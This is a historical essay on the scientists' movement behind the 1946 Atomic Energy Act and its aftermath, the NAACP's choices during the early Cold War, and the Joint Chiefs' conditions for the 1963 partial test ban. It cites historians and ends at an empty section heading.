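Many of these scientists felt responsible for the bomb but had no say in its use. In July 1945 Leo Szilard, a physicist at the project's Chicago laboratory, organised a petition asking President Harry Truman not to drop the bomb on Japan without first publishing the surrender terms and giving Japan a chance to accept them. The petition had no effect. In November, scientists from several of the wartime sites formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists.

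*American Science in an Age of Anxiety* (Wang 1999) describes the movement's two main political aims as a civilian commission to oversee atomic energy at home and international control to keep it peaceful everywhere. The scientists also wanted to publish and discuss their research freely again. According to *A peril and a hope* (Smith 1965), the standard history of the movement, they based these aims on the argument that no country could keep a monopoly of the bomb, that there was no effective defence against it, and that an arms race would probably destroy civilisation. If this was right, secrecy would gain the United States a few years at most, and only an agreement between governments could make anyone safe.

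Encyclopedia.com's *Federation of American Scientists* puts the movement at roughly 3,000 people, a minority of American scientists, although about nine in ten Manhattan Project scientists supported the Federation's mission. Some senior figures stayed out of the movement, including Ernest Lawrence, who ran the radiation laboratory at Berkeley and discouraged scientists from joining organisations with non-scientific aims.

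### The May-Johnson bill

Two War Department lawyers drafted the first bill, which Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced on 3 October 1945 with Truman's support. It provided for a part-time commission, but an administrator and a deputy would have held most of the daily power, and both could be serving military officers. Anyone who broke the secrecy rules could have gone to prison for up to ten years. According to the American Physical Society, many physicists thought the bill threatened their entire discipline.

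General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, testified for the bill, as did Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the government's two leading scientific administrators. They argued that only a government body with sweeping powers could prevent misuse. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* notes that Lawrence and Enrico Fermi also found the bill acceptable, as did Oppenheimer, with some misgivings. The opposition came mostly from less prominent scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge.

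May allowed one day of hearings, and this was the scientists' first complaint. Szilard and others went to Washington to lobby Congress, and May agreed to a second day, when Szilard testified. The Federation had only a small office and one secretary, but it found much larger allies. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* lists the League of Women Voters, the General Federation of Women's Clubs, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, one of the two big union federations.

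The scientists also had help in the government. The War Department had not cleared the bill with the Bureau of the Budget, and John Snyder, who ran the office managing the return to a peacetime economy, criticized it in an analysis for Truman. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, delayed the bill, and Truman then withdrew his support. The scientists' campaign made the bill controversial, but the campaign might well have failed without officials who had their own reasons to keep the army from controlling a new industry.

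### McMahon's bill and the spy scare

Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut, persuaded the Senate to create a special committee on atomic energy and became its chairman. Edward Condon, a physicist who had opposed the May-Johnson bill, advised the committee. On 20 December McMahon introduced a bill that closely reflected the scientists' views. Under it, five full-time civilians would run atomic energy, and research would be as open as possible. McMahon presented the choice between the two bills as one between civilian and military control. The slogan was effective but somewhat unfair, since civilians could also lead the commission proposed in the May-Johnson bill. It also drew attention away from secrecy, which mattered just as much to the scientists.

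In February 1946 the public learned that Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk who had defected from the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had exposed a spy ring. The Canadian authorities detained 22 people. Groves told McMahon's committee in a closed session that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, had given the Soviet Union information about the bomb project. The spy case made it harder to argue that scientists could be trusted to decide for themselves what to publish.

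Vandenberg proposed a military board that could appeal to the president against the commission's decisions. The committee approved it in March by ten votes to one, with McMahon voting against. *Brass Hats Scheme to Keep Control of Atomic Energy* (Morrow, 1946), an article in a Trotskyist newspaper, reported his warning that officers could use this "liaison" to check the civilians. The scientists and their allies organised a second campaign, and tens of thousands of people wrote to the committee. Vandenberg then narrowed his amendment to matters of military application, and the board had to persuade the secretary of war or navy before a dispute could reach the president.

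The Senate passed the bill by voice vote on 1 June, after little more than two hours of debate, according to Time. The House added a military member to the commission, but the senators, led by Vandenberg, made the House back down and kept the commission all-civilian. Vandenberg had also written the amendment that alarmed the scientists. Truman signed the Act on 1 August 1946.

### What the scientists backed and what they got

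| | May-Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon's bill, December 1945 | Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would run atomic energy | Part-time commissioners and a powerful administrator | Five full-time civilians | Five full-time civilians |
| Role for the armed forces | Officers could be administrator and deputy | No reserved place | A liaison committee with a route of appeal to the president; an officer in charge of military applications |
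| Information | Strict secrecy, with up to ten years in prison | Release "with the utmost liberality" that the president's policies allowed | Secret unless the commission released it; up to 20 years in prison, or death for some offences |

Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes how McMahon's section on "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information". The new section created a category called restricted data, which covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. Information normally becomes secret when an official classifies a document, but restricted data was secret from the start. A university physicist who worked out such information alone could therefore hold restricted data without ever having seen a government file.

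As enacted, U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) allowed the death penalty for passing on restricted data with intent to injure the United States, if a jury recommended it. It also required the FBI to investigate the "character, associations, and loyalty" of everyone the commission employed and everyone who received such data from its contractors. The liaison committee could decide for itself which matters "relate to military applications", so Vandenberg's narrower wording limited it less than it seemed to.

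The scientists did keep some protection for open research. The commission's research contracts could not restrict publication beyond what the law prohibited, which protected work in medicine and basic physics. Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had just lobbied Congress, called the bill "terrible but not as bad as it might have been" in The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*. He thought it gave only the appearance of civilian control. One of his complaints was mistaken, since the liaison committee did have to keep the commission informed of the armed forces' atomic work. But he was right that much would depend on whom the president appointed.

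### The plans for international control

The scientists had more influence over the first American plan for international control than over the Act. In January 1946 the State Department asked a board of five consultants to prepare the plan. David Lilienthal, who then ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the board, and Oppenheimer supplied most of the ideas. The plan, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, appeared that March.

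The consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run all the dangerous plants, while countries could carry on safer work under licence. Any nation that opened its own uranium plant would be breaking the rules, whatever it claimed the plant was for. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that a government that seized those on its territory would gain no great advantage and the others would have time to respond. The consultants rejected a ban that relied on inspectors because it would need a great many of them to check every mine and factory, and good scientists would not want to spend their careers as detectives. Inspectors would also quarrel with the governments they were watching and might still miss a secret programme.

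Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Lilienthal wrote in his diary that the news made him "quite sick". Baruch kept the international authority but added punishments for violators that no great power could veto. Under the version he presented on 14 June, the United States would also keep its bombs until the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that every country first outlaw and destroy its atomic weapons and then discuss controls. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

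Many of the scientists disliked Baruch's changes, particularly on the veto. A more flexible negotiator might have kept the talks going for longer, but probably would not have got a treaty. Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb programme in August 1945, and even the plan in the original report would have put foreigners in charge of mines and factories on Soviet soil. The Americans would not give up the bomb in exchange for only a promise. The scientists' movement had no means of putting pressure on Moscow, though it could influence what Washington offered.

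The Act allowed for a treaty, since any provision that conflicted with an international agreement would lose its force. But it prohibited exchanging information with other countries on the industrial use of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective safeguards existed. This cut off Britain, which had helped to build the bomb and had a secret wartime agreement about sharing the results. British ministers decided in January 1947 to build their own bomb. They might have done so anyway, but the American refusal gave them another reason. McMahon told Winston Churchill in 1952 that Congress would not have passed the Act if it had seen the wartime agreement.

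### The stockpile under civilian control

The Atomic Energy Commission took over from the army on 1 January 1947, with Lilienthal as its chairman. *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), the Commission's official history, recounts that the new commissioners found hardly any bombs ready for use and reported this to Truman on 3 April. Scientists had been leaving Los Alamos since the end of the war, and the Commission began rebuilding the laboratory and repairing the reactors that produced plutonium.

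The United States had 9 atomic weapons in 1946, 50 in 1948, 299 in 1950, 841 in 1952 and 1,703 in 1954, according to figures the Department of Defense later declassified. The Soviet Union's first test in August 1949 and the Korean War, which began in June 1950, explain much of the increase after 1949. Lilienthal's Commission could not have refused to build these weapons, because the Act had the president decide each year how much material it would produce. Truman relied heavily on what the armed forces said they needed. Civilian management may even have sped up the work by making it more attractive to scientists who had not wanted to stay under Groves.

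Civilians did affect who held the finished weapons. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains that the Commission kept almost the entire stockpile while Truman was president, because officials feared that the armed forces might use it too soon. When the defense secretary asked for custody in 1948, Truman refused, saying he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop a bomb. The armed forces got nine complete weapons in April 1951, during the Korean War, but only after Truman personally approved the transfer. Under Dwight Eisenhower they took over nearly all the rest. This required no new law, because the Act let the president order the Commission to deliver weapons whenever he thought it necessary.

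### The hydrogen bomb

The Act gave scientists an official voice through a General Advisory Committee of nine civilians. Oppenheimer was its first chairman, and Conant and Fermi were members. In October 1949, after the Soviet test, the Commission asked the committee whether to begin an urgent programme to build a hydrogen bomb. An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb would use an atomic bomb to fuse light atoms, and its potential power had no obvious limit.

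All eight members who attended advised against it, because nobody yet had a workable design and the effort would divert reactors from making plutonium. They also had moral objections. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that such a bomb might become "a weapon of genocide" and should never be produced. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted the United States first to invite other countries to join it in pledging not to develop one. The committee's report still recommended making more atomic bombs, including small ones for the battlefield.

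The commissioners also opposed the programme, by three to two. The armed forces wanted the new bomb, and so did McMahon, who now chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy and pressed Truman hard to build it. McMahon had wanted civilians to run the weapons programme, but he had never promised to keep it small. On 31 January 1950 Truman met three advisers, including Lilienthal, who explained his doubts. The meeting lasted about seven minutes, and Truman decided to go ahead. The device the Commission tested in November 1952 was roughly 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

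Truman may have been right that the Soviet Union would build a hydrogen bomb whatever the United States did. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet bomb and later became a dissident, thought that Stalin would have treated American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. But Truman never tested this by making the offer that Fermi and Rabi suggested. The advisers were able to put their case to the government, as Szilard had not been in 1945, but they had no way to make Truman reconsider when he disagreed with them.

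### The security system and the Oppenheimer hearing

The FBI checks soon affected people much less famous than Oppenheimer. After investigators questioned two physicists, the Blewetts, at length about their politics, Lilienthal complained in his diary that the investigators treated support for international control as "derogatory information". International control, the movement's main aim and American policy in 1946, had become a reason to doubt a scientist's loyalty. In March 1948 the House Un-American Activities Committee called Condon one of the weakest links in atomic security, though it never proved anything against him. Physicists who needed a clearance to work had good reason to keep quiet, and Wang shows how many such cases narrowed what scientists were prepared to argue for in public.

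Oppenheimer's case began in November 1953, when William Borden, formerly McMahon's chief aide on the congressional committee, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets, and the Commission drew up charges. Its chairman was now Lewis Strauss, who had been one of the two commissioners who favoured the hydrogen bomb. Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's communist friends and relatives, whom the army had known about when it employed him, but one concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

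A three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954. Oppenheimer admitted having lied to security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. This was a serious matter, but the proceedings were unfair. The FBI had been listening to his conversations with his lawyers, and they could not see the secret documents that the Commission's lawyer used against him. The board found him loyal but recommended by two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because he had shown too little enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb. On 29 June, the day before his clearance would have expired, the Commission agreed by four votes to one. It said it was judging his character and associations, not his opinions.

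Physics World's *Atomic secrets and the red scare* calls the hearing "a humiliating show trial". In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the US energy secretary annulled the decision because the process had been flawed. Groves's army had cleared Oppenheimer during the war. The civilian agency that the scientists had campaigned for revoked his clearance under the standard of character, associations and loyalty that Congress had written into the Act in 1946.

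### Did civilian control matter?

This history makes Furry's 1946 verdict, that the scientists had won only the appearance of control, look even stronger. The armed forces got the weapons they asked for, and the secrecy rules were harsher than those in the bill the scientists had defeated. In 1950 Truman overruled the scientists' advice on the hydrogen bomb, and in 1954 the government disgraced Oppenheimer, who had led the advisers, by revoking his security clearance.

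However, FAS, an heir to the movement, credits the Federation in *Our History* with helping to pass the law that kept the arsenal under civilian control. The National WWII Museum also says the scientists achieved their broader aims, citing the national laboratories that the Commission supported. Its claim that restrictions on sharing nuclear discoveries were relaxed is overstated, at least for discoveries related to weapons. But the Commission did fund a great deal of open research and supply hospitals with radioactive materials.

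Civilian custody is better evidence that the Act mattered. For about six years, including the most dangerous months of the Korean War, an officer who wanted to use an atomic bomb would normally have needed the president to release it first. A president could have imposed the same rule by order, as later presidents did when the armed forces held the weapons. But Truman found it easier to refuse the generals when the law had already put the bombs in civilian custody.

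The two verdicts differ mainly because they are based on different aims. Civilian control settled who would manage the weapons, and it did that reasonably well, but it was never likely to determine how many were built. The scientists had relied on international control for that, and once the negotiations failed, nothing in the Act limited the stockpile.

### The five questions

The scientists, the smaller partner, wanted a civilian commission, open research and international control of the bomb. The senators and White House officials who took up their cause, the larger partner, wanted to keep the army from running a new branch of science and industry, but they also wanted to protect American secrets and, as the Cold War intensified, to stay ahead of the Soviet Union.

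The politicians got nearly all of what they wanted. The scientists got the civilian commission, research money and seats on an advisory committee, but only part of the openness they wanted and no international control. Gamson would have classed the outcome on civilian control as a full response. The outcome on the hydrogen bomb was closer to co-optation, because the advisers had a recognised place but the president rejected the policy they recommended.

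To save the civilian commission, the scientists accepted secrecy rules that they had campaigned against a few months earlier. The rules did more harm later, when they gave officials power over the careers of people who disagreed with them. The scientists probably could not have got milder rules in the summer of 1946, when the spy scare was still fresh, and rejecting the Act would have left the army in charge for longer.

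In 1945 the scientists had leverage because they could leave. They were already returning to their universities, and officials knew the laboratories could not run without them. During the campaign for civilian control, according to the Nuclear Museum, Fermi insisted that scientists were not refusing to work for the government but were unable to. By 1950 refusing had much less effect, because others were willing to do the work. Hans Bethe, a leading theoretical physicist on the wartime project, declined to work on the hydrogen bomb but joined after the Korean War began. Oppenheimer and Conant considered resigning from the advisory committee over Truman's decision to develop it, but stayed until their terms ended in 1952.

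## The NAACP and the early Cold War, 1944 to 1954

In May 1954, the Supreme Court ruled in *Brown v. Board of Education* that states could not separate schoolchildren by race. Ten days later, a security board recommended against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance. The Cold War had made American officials suspicious of dissent, but it also gave them a reason to oppose segregation, which was embarrassing the country abroad. Lawyers for the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the oldest and largest civil rights organisation in the United States, argued *Brown* with the Justice Department's support. By then the NAACP had stopped asking the United Nations for help, dismissed one of its founders and passed a resolution against communists in its branches.

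### An embarrassment abroad

After the Second World War the United States and the Soviet Union competed for influence in Asia and Africa, where many colonies were about to win independence from white rulers. American officials presented their country as the champion of freedom, while southern states kept black children out of white schools and stopped most black adults from voting. *Desegregation as a Cold War Imperative* (Dudziak, 1988) used State Department files to show how much this contradiction worried American diplomats. In 1949 the embassy in Moscow listed the "Negro question" among the main themes of Soviet propaganda about the United States.

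Friendly countries complained too. In November 1947 Haiti's agriculture minister, François Georges, arrived for a conference in Biloxi, Mississippi, and learned that he could not stay in the hotel with the other guests because of his colour. He went home, and Haiti's ambassador protested. In 1950 a Dutch official told the American embassy that anti-American propaganda generally had little effect in the Netherlands, but that criticism of American racism worked very well in Europe and even better in Asia.

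The State Department first tried publicity, sending black speakers abroad to describe progress at home. One of them, Max Yergan, told an audience in Lagos in 1952 that communists had exploited black Americans. A listener asked whether the American Constitution had also broken its promises to them. A government review that August concluded that efforts to counter communist propaganda about race had not fully succeeded. Officials needed real change to report, but southern Democrats in Congress would not allow it.

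The administration therefore turned to the courts. In December 1947 the Justice Department, though not a party to the case, filed an amicus brief to advise the judges against enforcing agreements not to sell homes to black buyers. The brief quoted a letter by Dean Acheson of the State Department about how discrimination harmed foreign relations. The Justice Department later opposed segregation in railway dining cars and universities, and its side won each time.

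The *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (1952) in *Brown* made the argument at greater length. The government told the Court that discrimination "furnishes grist for the Communist propaganda mills" and makes even friendly nations doubt America's commitment to democracy. Acheson, by then secretary of state, added that the damage had grown steadily over six years. The brief also described Washington restaurants and hotels that turned away foreign officials they mistook for black Americans, then served them once they proved they were foreign.

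Within an hour of the ruling, the Voice of America, the government's foreign broadcasting service, was announcing it to Eastern Europe.

### The order to the armed forces

President Harry Truman had already acted on his own authority by signing Executive Order 9981 on 26 July 1948. The order promised equal treatment and opportunity in the armed forces regardless of race and set up a committee to examine how the services could provide it. It did not mention segregation, but Truman soon confirmed that he meant to end it.

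Foreign opinion was only one of Truman's reasons for the order. That spring A. Philip Randolph, a black trade union leader, had told senators that he would urge young men to refuse to serve in a segregated army. Truman also faced a difficult election, in which black voters could decide the result in several large northern states. Randolph called off his campaign after the order, which suggests that his threat had worked.

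The army kept many of its all-black units until the Korean War, when commanders who were short of men began to put black soldiers in white units. It had abolished the last all-black units by the end of 1954. The historian Carol Anderson, in *Eyes Off the Prize*, accuses Truman of often practising "symbolic equality" by issuing orders with little money behind them and no penalty for ignoring them. That describes many of his measures fairly, but his order to the armed forces eventually changed how hundreds of thousands of men lived.

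### The petition to the United Nations

The NAACP had wanted much more than desegregation. Towards the end of the Second World War, according to Anderson, its leaders decided that only human rights could repair the damage done by slavery and segregation. Human rights, as the new United Nations was beginning to define them, included education, health care, housing and work as well as civil rights, by which Anderson means equal treatment in law and politics. The NAACP had nearly 500,000 members and more than a million dollars to spend on the campaign, far more than any other black organisation.

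W. E. B. Du Bois, a historian and sociologist who had helped found the NAACP in 1909, returned to its staff in 1944 and became the main author of *An Appeal to the World*. The NAACP presented this petition to the United Nations on 23 October 1947. It described how Americans denied black people the vote, schooling and legal protection, and argued that this harmed democracy everywhere. Du Bois wrote, "It is not Russia that threatens the United States so much as Mississippi."

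A petition could achieve little unless a government took it up. Eleanor Roosevelt was the obvious person to ask because she sat on the NAACP's board and chaired the UN Commission on Human Rights. But she also represented the United States, and she refused to introduce the petition because it would harm the country's reputation. Du Bois later reported that the American delegation would not let any other country raise it either, and that Roosevelt had said she would probably resign if one did. The Soviet Union nevertheless proposed an investigation, and the Commission rejected the proposal on 4 December.

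Foreign governments were also an obstacle. Walter White, who ran the NAACP, recalled that the Soviet Union, Britain and South Africa were all eager for copies of the petition, but feared that if the United Nations acted for black Americans, it might next examine how they treated their own subjects. The petition still attracted attention. Tom Clark, the attorney general, said it had humiliated him, and used it to support his plans to enlarge the Justice Department's civil rights section.

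Roosevelt later weakened the human rights treaty the Commission was drafting. Anderson describes how she fought for a clause exempting the states of a federal country, so that a state such as Georgia could disregard the treaty. In 1952 she assured southerners that the treaty would not let Washington interfere in murder cases or insist on a right to education. She may have thought southern senators would reject anything stronger, but the clause removed most of what the NAACP had hoped to gain from the treaty.

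### Du Bois's dismissal and the resolution of 1950

In September 1948 White agreed to advise the American delegation at a UN meeting in Paris. Du Bois objected in a memorandum that this would tie the NAACP to Truman's foreign policy. The memorandum reached the press, and the board voted to dismiss Du Bois, the person in the NAACP most determined to take its case abroad. Communism was not the only issue, since he and White had disliked each other for years and Du Bois was supporting Henry Wallace, Truman's left-wing challenger for the presidency.

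In June 1950 the NAACP's annual convention condemned communist attempts to take over its branches. The delegates told the board to investigate and, if necessary, to suspend or expel any branch that had come under communist control.

The government acted against more radical groups that refused to make such a break. In 1951 the Civil Rights Congress, which the attorney general had listed as subversive, sent the United Nations a petition that accused the American government of genocide. The petition documented 153 killings and 344 other violent crimes against black people over six years. When William Patterson, the group's executive secretary, came home from delivering it in Paris, the government seized his passport. The same year, prosecutors charged Du Bois, then in his eighties, with failing to register as a foreign agent while working for a group that opposed nuclear weapons, but a judge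 acquitted him.

### What the NAACP dropped and what it kept

| Aim | In the mid-1940s | By 1954 |
|---|---|---|
| Equality before the law | Lawsuits against segregated schools and all-white primary elections | The same, often with the Justice Department's support |
| Jobs, housing and health care | Rights that governments had a duty to secure | Mainly an end to discrimination, including a fair-employment law that Congress would not pass |
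| Colonial independence | A demand at the founding of the United Nations | Still a cause, but with less criticism of American foreign policy |
| Outside scrutiny of the United States | The 1947 petition | Given up |

Anderson calls the results of this retreat devastating. She argues that the NAACP removed economic and social rights from its agenda, and that nobody else could press for them because the government had crushed the black left. The movement that followed could win court cases and votes but had little to offer people in northern slums. Her account of the agenda is a little too severe, since the NAACP kept campaigning for fair employment, though a law against discrimination in hiring does not help someone in a city with no jobs.

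Some historians see a similar loss in the unions. *Reframing Black Internationalism and Civil Rights during the Cold War* (Munro and Rocksborough-Smith, 2009) cites Gerald Horne's biography of Ferdinand Smith, a black leader of the seamen's union whom the Congress of Industrial Organizations expelled. Horne thinks such purges badly damaged the prospects for black freedom because they removed some of the most committed trade unionists.

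Berg (2003), in *Schwarze Bürgerrechte und liberaler Antikommunismus*, is more sympathetic to the NAACP. He argues that Black leaders could either join the anti-communists or face isolation and prosecution. On this view, the NAACP protected its branches and lawsuits by giving up what it could not defend. The experiences of Patterson and the Council on African Affairs support his argument. The Council, a left-wing group that campaigned against colonialism, dissolved itself in 1955 under government pressure.

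Anderson recognises most of these dangers herself, so she and Berg disagree largely about how much a bolder NAACP could have achieved. Berg is more convincing about the petition, because no great power wanted the United Nations to examine how it treated its own people, and southern senators could block any treaty that might have allowed it. Anderson is more persuasive on economic rights, which the NAACP could have pressed for at home without helping Moscow. Truman himself asked Congress for national health insurance, but his opponents called the plan socialism and Congress refused. A bolder NAACP might therefore have kept the idea alive without getting it passed.

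Both accounts assume that the NAACP broke with the communists under pressure. Arnesen replies in *The traditions of African-American anti-communism* that many black activists had opposed communism out of conviction for decades before the Cold War. Randolph, for example, had resigned as president of the National Negro Congress in 1940 because of communist influence over it. If White and his colleagues shared that conviction, the 1950 resolution was less of a sacrifice for them than it appears. But anti-communism can't explain why they gave up on outside scrutiny, which many people who disliked communism had supported.

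### Interest convergence

Derrick Bell, a law professor who had worked on school cases for the NAACP's legal arm, asked why the Supreme Court abandoned segregation in 1954 when black families had been challenging it for a century. In *Brown v. Board of Education and the Interest-Convergence Dilemma* (1980), he answered that black Americans' interest in equality would prevail "only when it converges with the interests of whites", a principle he called interest convergence. He added that courts would not order an effective remedy if it threatened the superior status of middle- and upper-class whites.

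Bell listed three ways ending segregation served white policymakers. It helped the United States compete with the communist countries for support in the third world. It reassured black Americans, many of whom had fought in the war and come home to discrimination and violence. It also removed an obstacle to industry in the South. Some white people opposed segregation simply because it was wrong, but he thought there were too few of them to end it.

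He expected such gains to weaken once the interests diverged. Poorer white people had never shared the elite's reasons for desegregation and felt betrayed by it. By the 1970s the Supreme Court was siding with white suburbs that wanted to keep control of their schools. In *Milliken v. Bradley* (1974), the Court limited judges' power to combine a mostly black city district with the white districts around it, which was often the only way to integrate the schools.

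Dudziak concludes that her evidence supports Bell, and she explains why the Cold War helped civil rights only to a limited extent. Foreign critics needed to see a clear statement that segregation was unconstitutional. Once the Court had made one, the government could blame racism on a few extremists. As securitization theorists might have predicted, it also had less reason to address the parts of the problem that foreigners seldom noticed. Dudziak later wrote that *Brown* improved America's image "whether or not actual desegregation followed". The Court's second ruling, in 1955, let school districts desegregate slowly, which did not conflict with foreign policy.

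President Dwight Eisenhower sent troops to Little Rock, Arkansas, in 1957, when a mob and the state's governor openly defied the courts. The result was token desegregation. Dudziak (1997) argues in *The Little Rock Crisis and Foreign Affairs* that this kind of formal equality was enough to serve the government's Cold War aims.

Interest convergence is hard to test, because a historian can nearly always find some way in which a reform helped the people who granted it. The claim that gains last only as long as the shared interest also needs qualifying. The armed forces did not bring back segregated units when the Cold War ended, and *Brown* is still law, although the will to enforce it against white resistance faded. The NAACP also helped to bring about the convergence. In 1947 it publicised American racism abroad, which helped to make segregation a diplomatic problem for the State Department.

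### How much the Cold War contributed

The NAACP's lawyers were winning cases before the Cold War began. In 1938 the Supreme Court ruled that Missouri had to offer a black applicant a legal education within the state, and in 1944 it struck down all-white primaries in Texas. The Justice Department later had cases to file briefs in only because of this earlier litigation and the families willing to sue.

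Migration also gave Truman a strong electoral reason to support civil rights, regardless of foreign press coverage. About 1.5 million black people left the South during the 1940s, mostly for northern and western cities where they could vote.

The Cold War explains the executive branch's behaviour better than the Supreme Court's. Dudziak found the same worries about foreign relations in confidential dispatches, where diplomats had no court to persuade, which suggests that foreign policy was more than a convenient argument for officials who already opposed segregation. She accepts that morality and electoral politics also influenced Truman, and she does not claim that the Cold War decided how the justices voted. The opinion in *Brown* does not mention it. Chance may have mattered more inside the Court, since Chief Justice Fred Vinson died in 1953, before the case was decided, and his successor,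 Earl Warren, persuaded all his colleagues to join one opinion.

Congress is the best evidence that security concerns were not enough, because its members heard the same foreign criticism but passed no civil rights law until 1957. Herman Talmadge, the governor of Georgia, even used anti-communism to oppose desegregation, claiming that communists were behind it. He also asked, "Who cares what Pravda prints?" The foreign-policy argument persuaded officials who had to deal with foreigners much more than politicians who answered only to white southern voters.

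### The five questions

The NAACP, the smaller partner, wanted economic and social rights, an end to legal segregation, independence for the colonies, and a way to hold the United States accountable internationally. The Truman administration wanted a better reputation abroad and Black votes at home, without losing the support of southern Democrats in Congress.

*Brown* gave the administration a ruling it could broadcast, although Truman had left office by then. The NAACP got *Brown* itself, the desegregation of the armed forces, and the government's support in court, though most southern black children were still in segregated schools ten years after the ruling. Gamson would have counted this as a full response on legal equality. On human rights the result was co-optation, because White had a place beside the American delegation but the petition achieved nothing.

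In return, the NAACP gave up the petition, much of its economic programme and its freedom to attack American foreign policy. It also parted with Du Bois and left-wing allies who might have kept those causes alive. Some of its leaders were glad to see the communists go, so these were not purely concessions to Truman.

The NAACP could have left the alliance, but it would have risked being put on the attorney general's list of subversive organizations, as the Civil Rights Congress was. It could sue without the administration's permission, and its members in the North could vote for someone else. It kept this outside leverage throughout and made its largest gains where it could use it. It had no comparable way to make the United Nations or the Senate act on human rights.

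## Military consent to arms control: the test ban and biological weapons

An American arms control treaty needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and in the 1960s many senators would not support one that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, considered dangerous. In 1963 the Chiefs accepted a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, on condition that the government kept testing aggressively underground. In 1969 President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons altogether, although the Chiefs would have preferred to keep them, and he made the Chiefs no comparable promise.

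### The campaign against fallout

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion was more than twice as powerful as the bomb's designers had expected. Radioactive ash fell on people living on nearby islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. A month later Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, proposed a "standstill agreement" on tests.

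Fallout soon worried parents much further away. Strontium-90, which nuclear explosions produce, behaves like calcium, so it passes from grass into cows' milk and from milk into children's bones. In December 1958 scientists and volunteers in St. Louis began collecting baby teeth to measure it, eventually gathering around 300,000. Children born there in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950. The chemist Linus Pauling collected signatures against testing from more than 11,000 scientists, and in November 1961 about 50,000 women marched in 60 American cities.

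Many of these campaigners wanted to limit nuclear weapons as well as keep fallout out of milk. The Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) saw an end to all tests as the first step towards disarmament, because a country that can't test will find it hard to develop new kinds of bomb. The atomic scientists of the 1940s had hoped to stop the arms race through international control, and a complete test ban was a more modest way to slow it. But a well-contained underground explosion releases very little radiation, so a government could address the contamination by testing underground and still develop new bombs.

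### From a complete ban to a partial one

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated. The Soviet Union started again in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President John F. Kennedy pushed harder for an agreement, and in June 1963 he announced that the United States would hold no more atmospheric tests as long as other countries held none.

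The negotiators could not agree on how to check for underground tests. Seismometers could detect the shock of an explosion but could not always distinguish a small bomb from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 they were asking for seven visits a year, while the Soviet government, which regarded inspectors as spies, offered two or three. Explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water were much easier to detect from a distance. In Moscow that July, the negotiators set aside the complete ban and agreed in less than two weeks on a treaty prohibiting tests in those three places.

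### The Joint Chiefs' four conditions

The Joint Chiefs worried that the treaty would create "euphoria" and make Americans careless about the Soviet Union. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* sets out the four conditions, called safeguards, that the Chiefs attached to their support.

| What the Chiefs asked for in 1963 | What happened later |
|---|---|
| "Comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground tests | The tests continued until 1992 |
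| Modern weapons laboratories that could attract good scientists | The laboratories survived, and in 1993 Congress set up a programme to maintain their skills without testing |
| Readiness to resume atmospheric tests promptly | President Gerald Ford relaxed this in 1976, and Congress banned spending on it in 1993 |
| Better ways to detect foreign tests and monitor Soviet and Chinese nuclear work | The United States launched its first satellites for detecting nuclear explosions in October 1963 |

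Kennedy gave the Senate's leaders "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" in a 10 September letter that included the safeguards in slightly different words. The Congressional Research Service credits the letter with winning over Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, and through him the Senate. The Department of Defense also made specific commitments. In *Letter From the Deputy Secretary of Defense*, Gilpatric told the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee how many underground tests the Department planned for the coming year, so the chairman could complain if it fell short. The number is still secret.

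Time reported that the secretaries of state and defense, the director of the CIA and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs all testified for the test ban treaty. A supporter quoted in the Congressional Record's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963) told the Senate that every witness except the physicist Edward Teller thought its advantages outweighed its risks. This overstated the armed forces' enthusiasm. General Curtis LeMay, who ran the air force, had said he would probably have opposed the treaty if the government had not already signed it.

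Norman Cousins, a founder of SANE, helped build public support by organising a publicity drive that summer with Kennedy's encouragement. By September about four in five Americans supported the treaty. The Senate approved it on 24 September by 80 votes to 19. Republicans cast 25 of the 80 votes, and the treaty would have failed if 15 of them had voted the other way, so Dirksen's support mattered a great deal. Cousins could make a vote against the treaty unpopular, but he lacked the Chiefs' ability to assure worried senators that the country would still be safe. The Chiefs used this leverage when they set their conditions.

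### Less fallout, more tests

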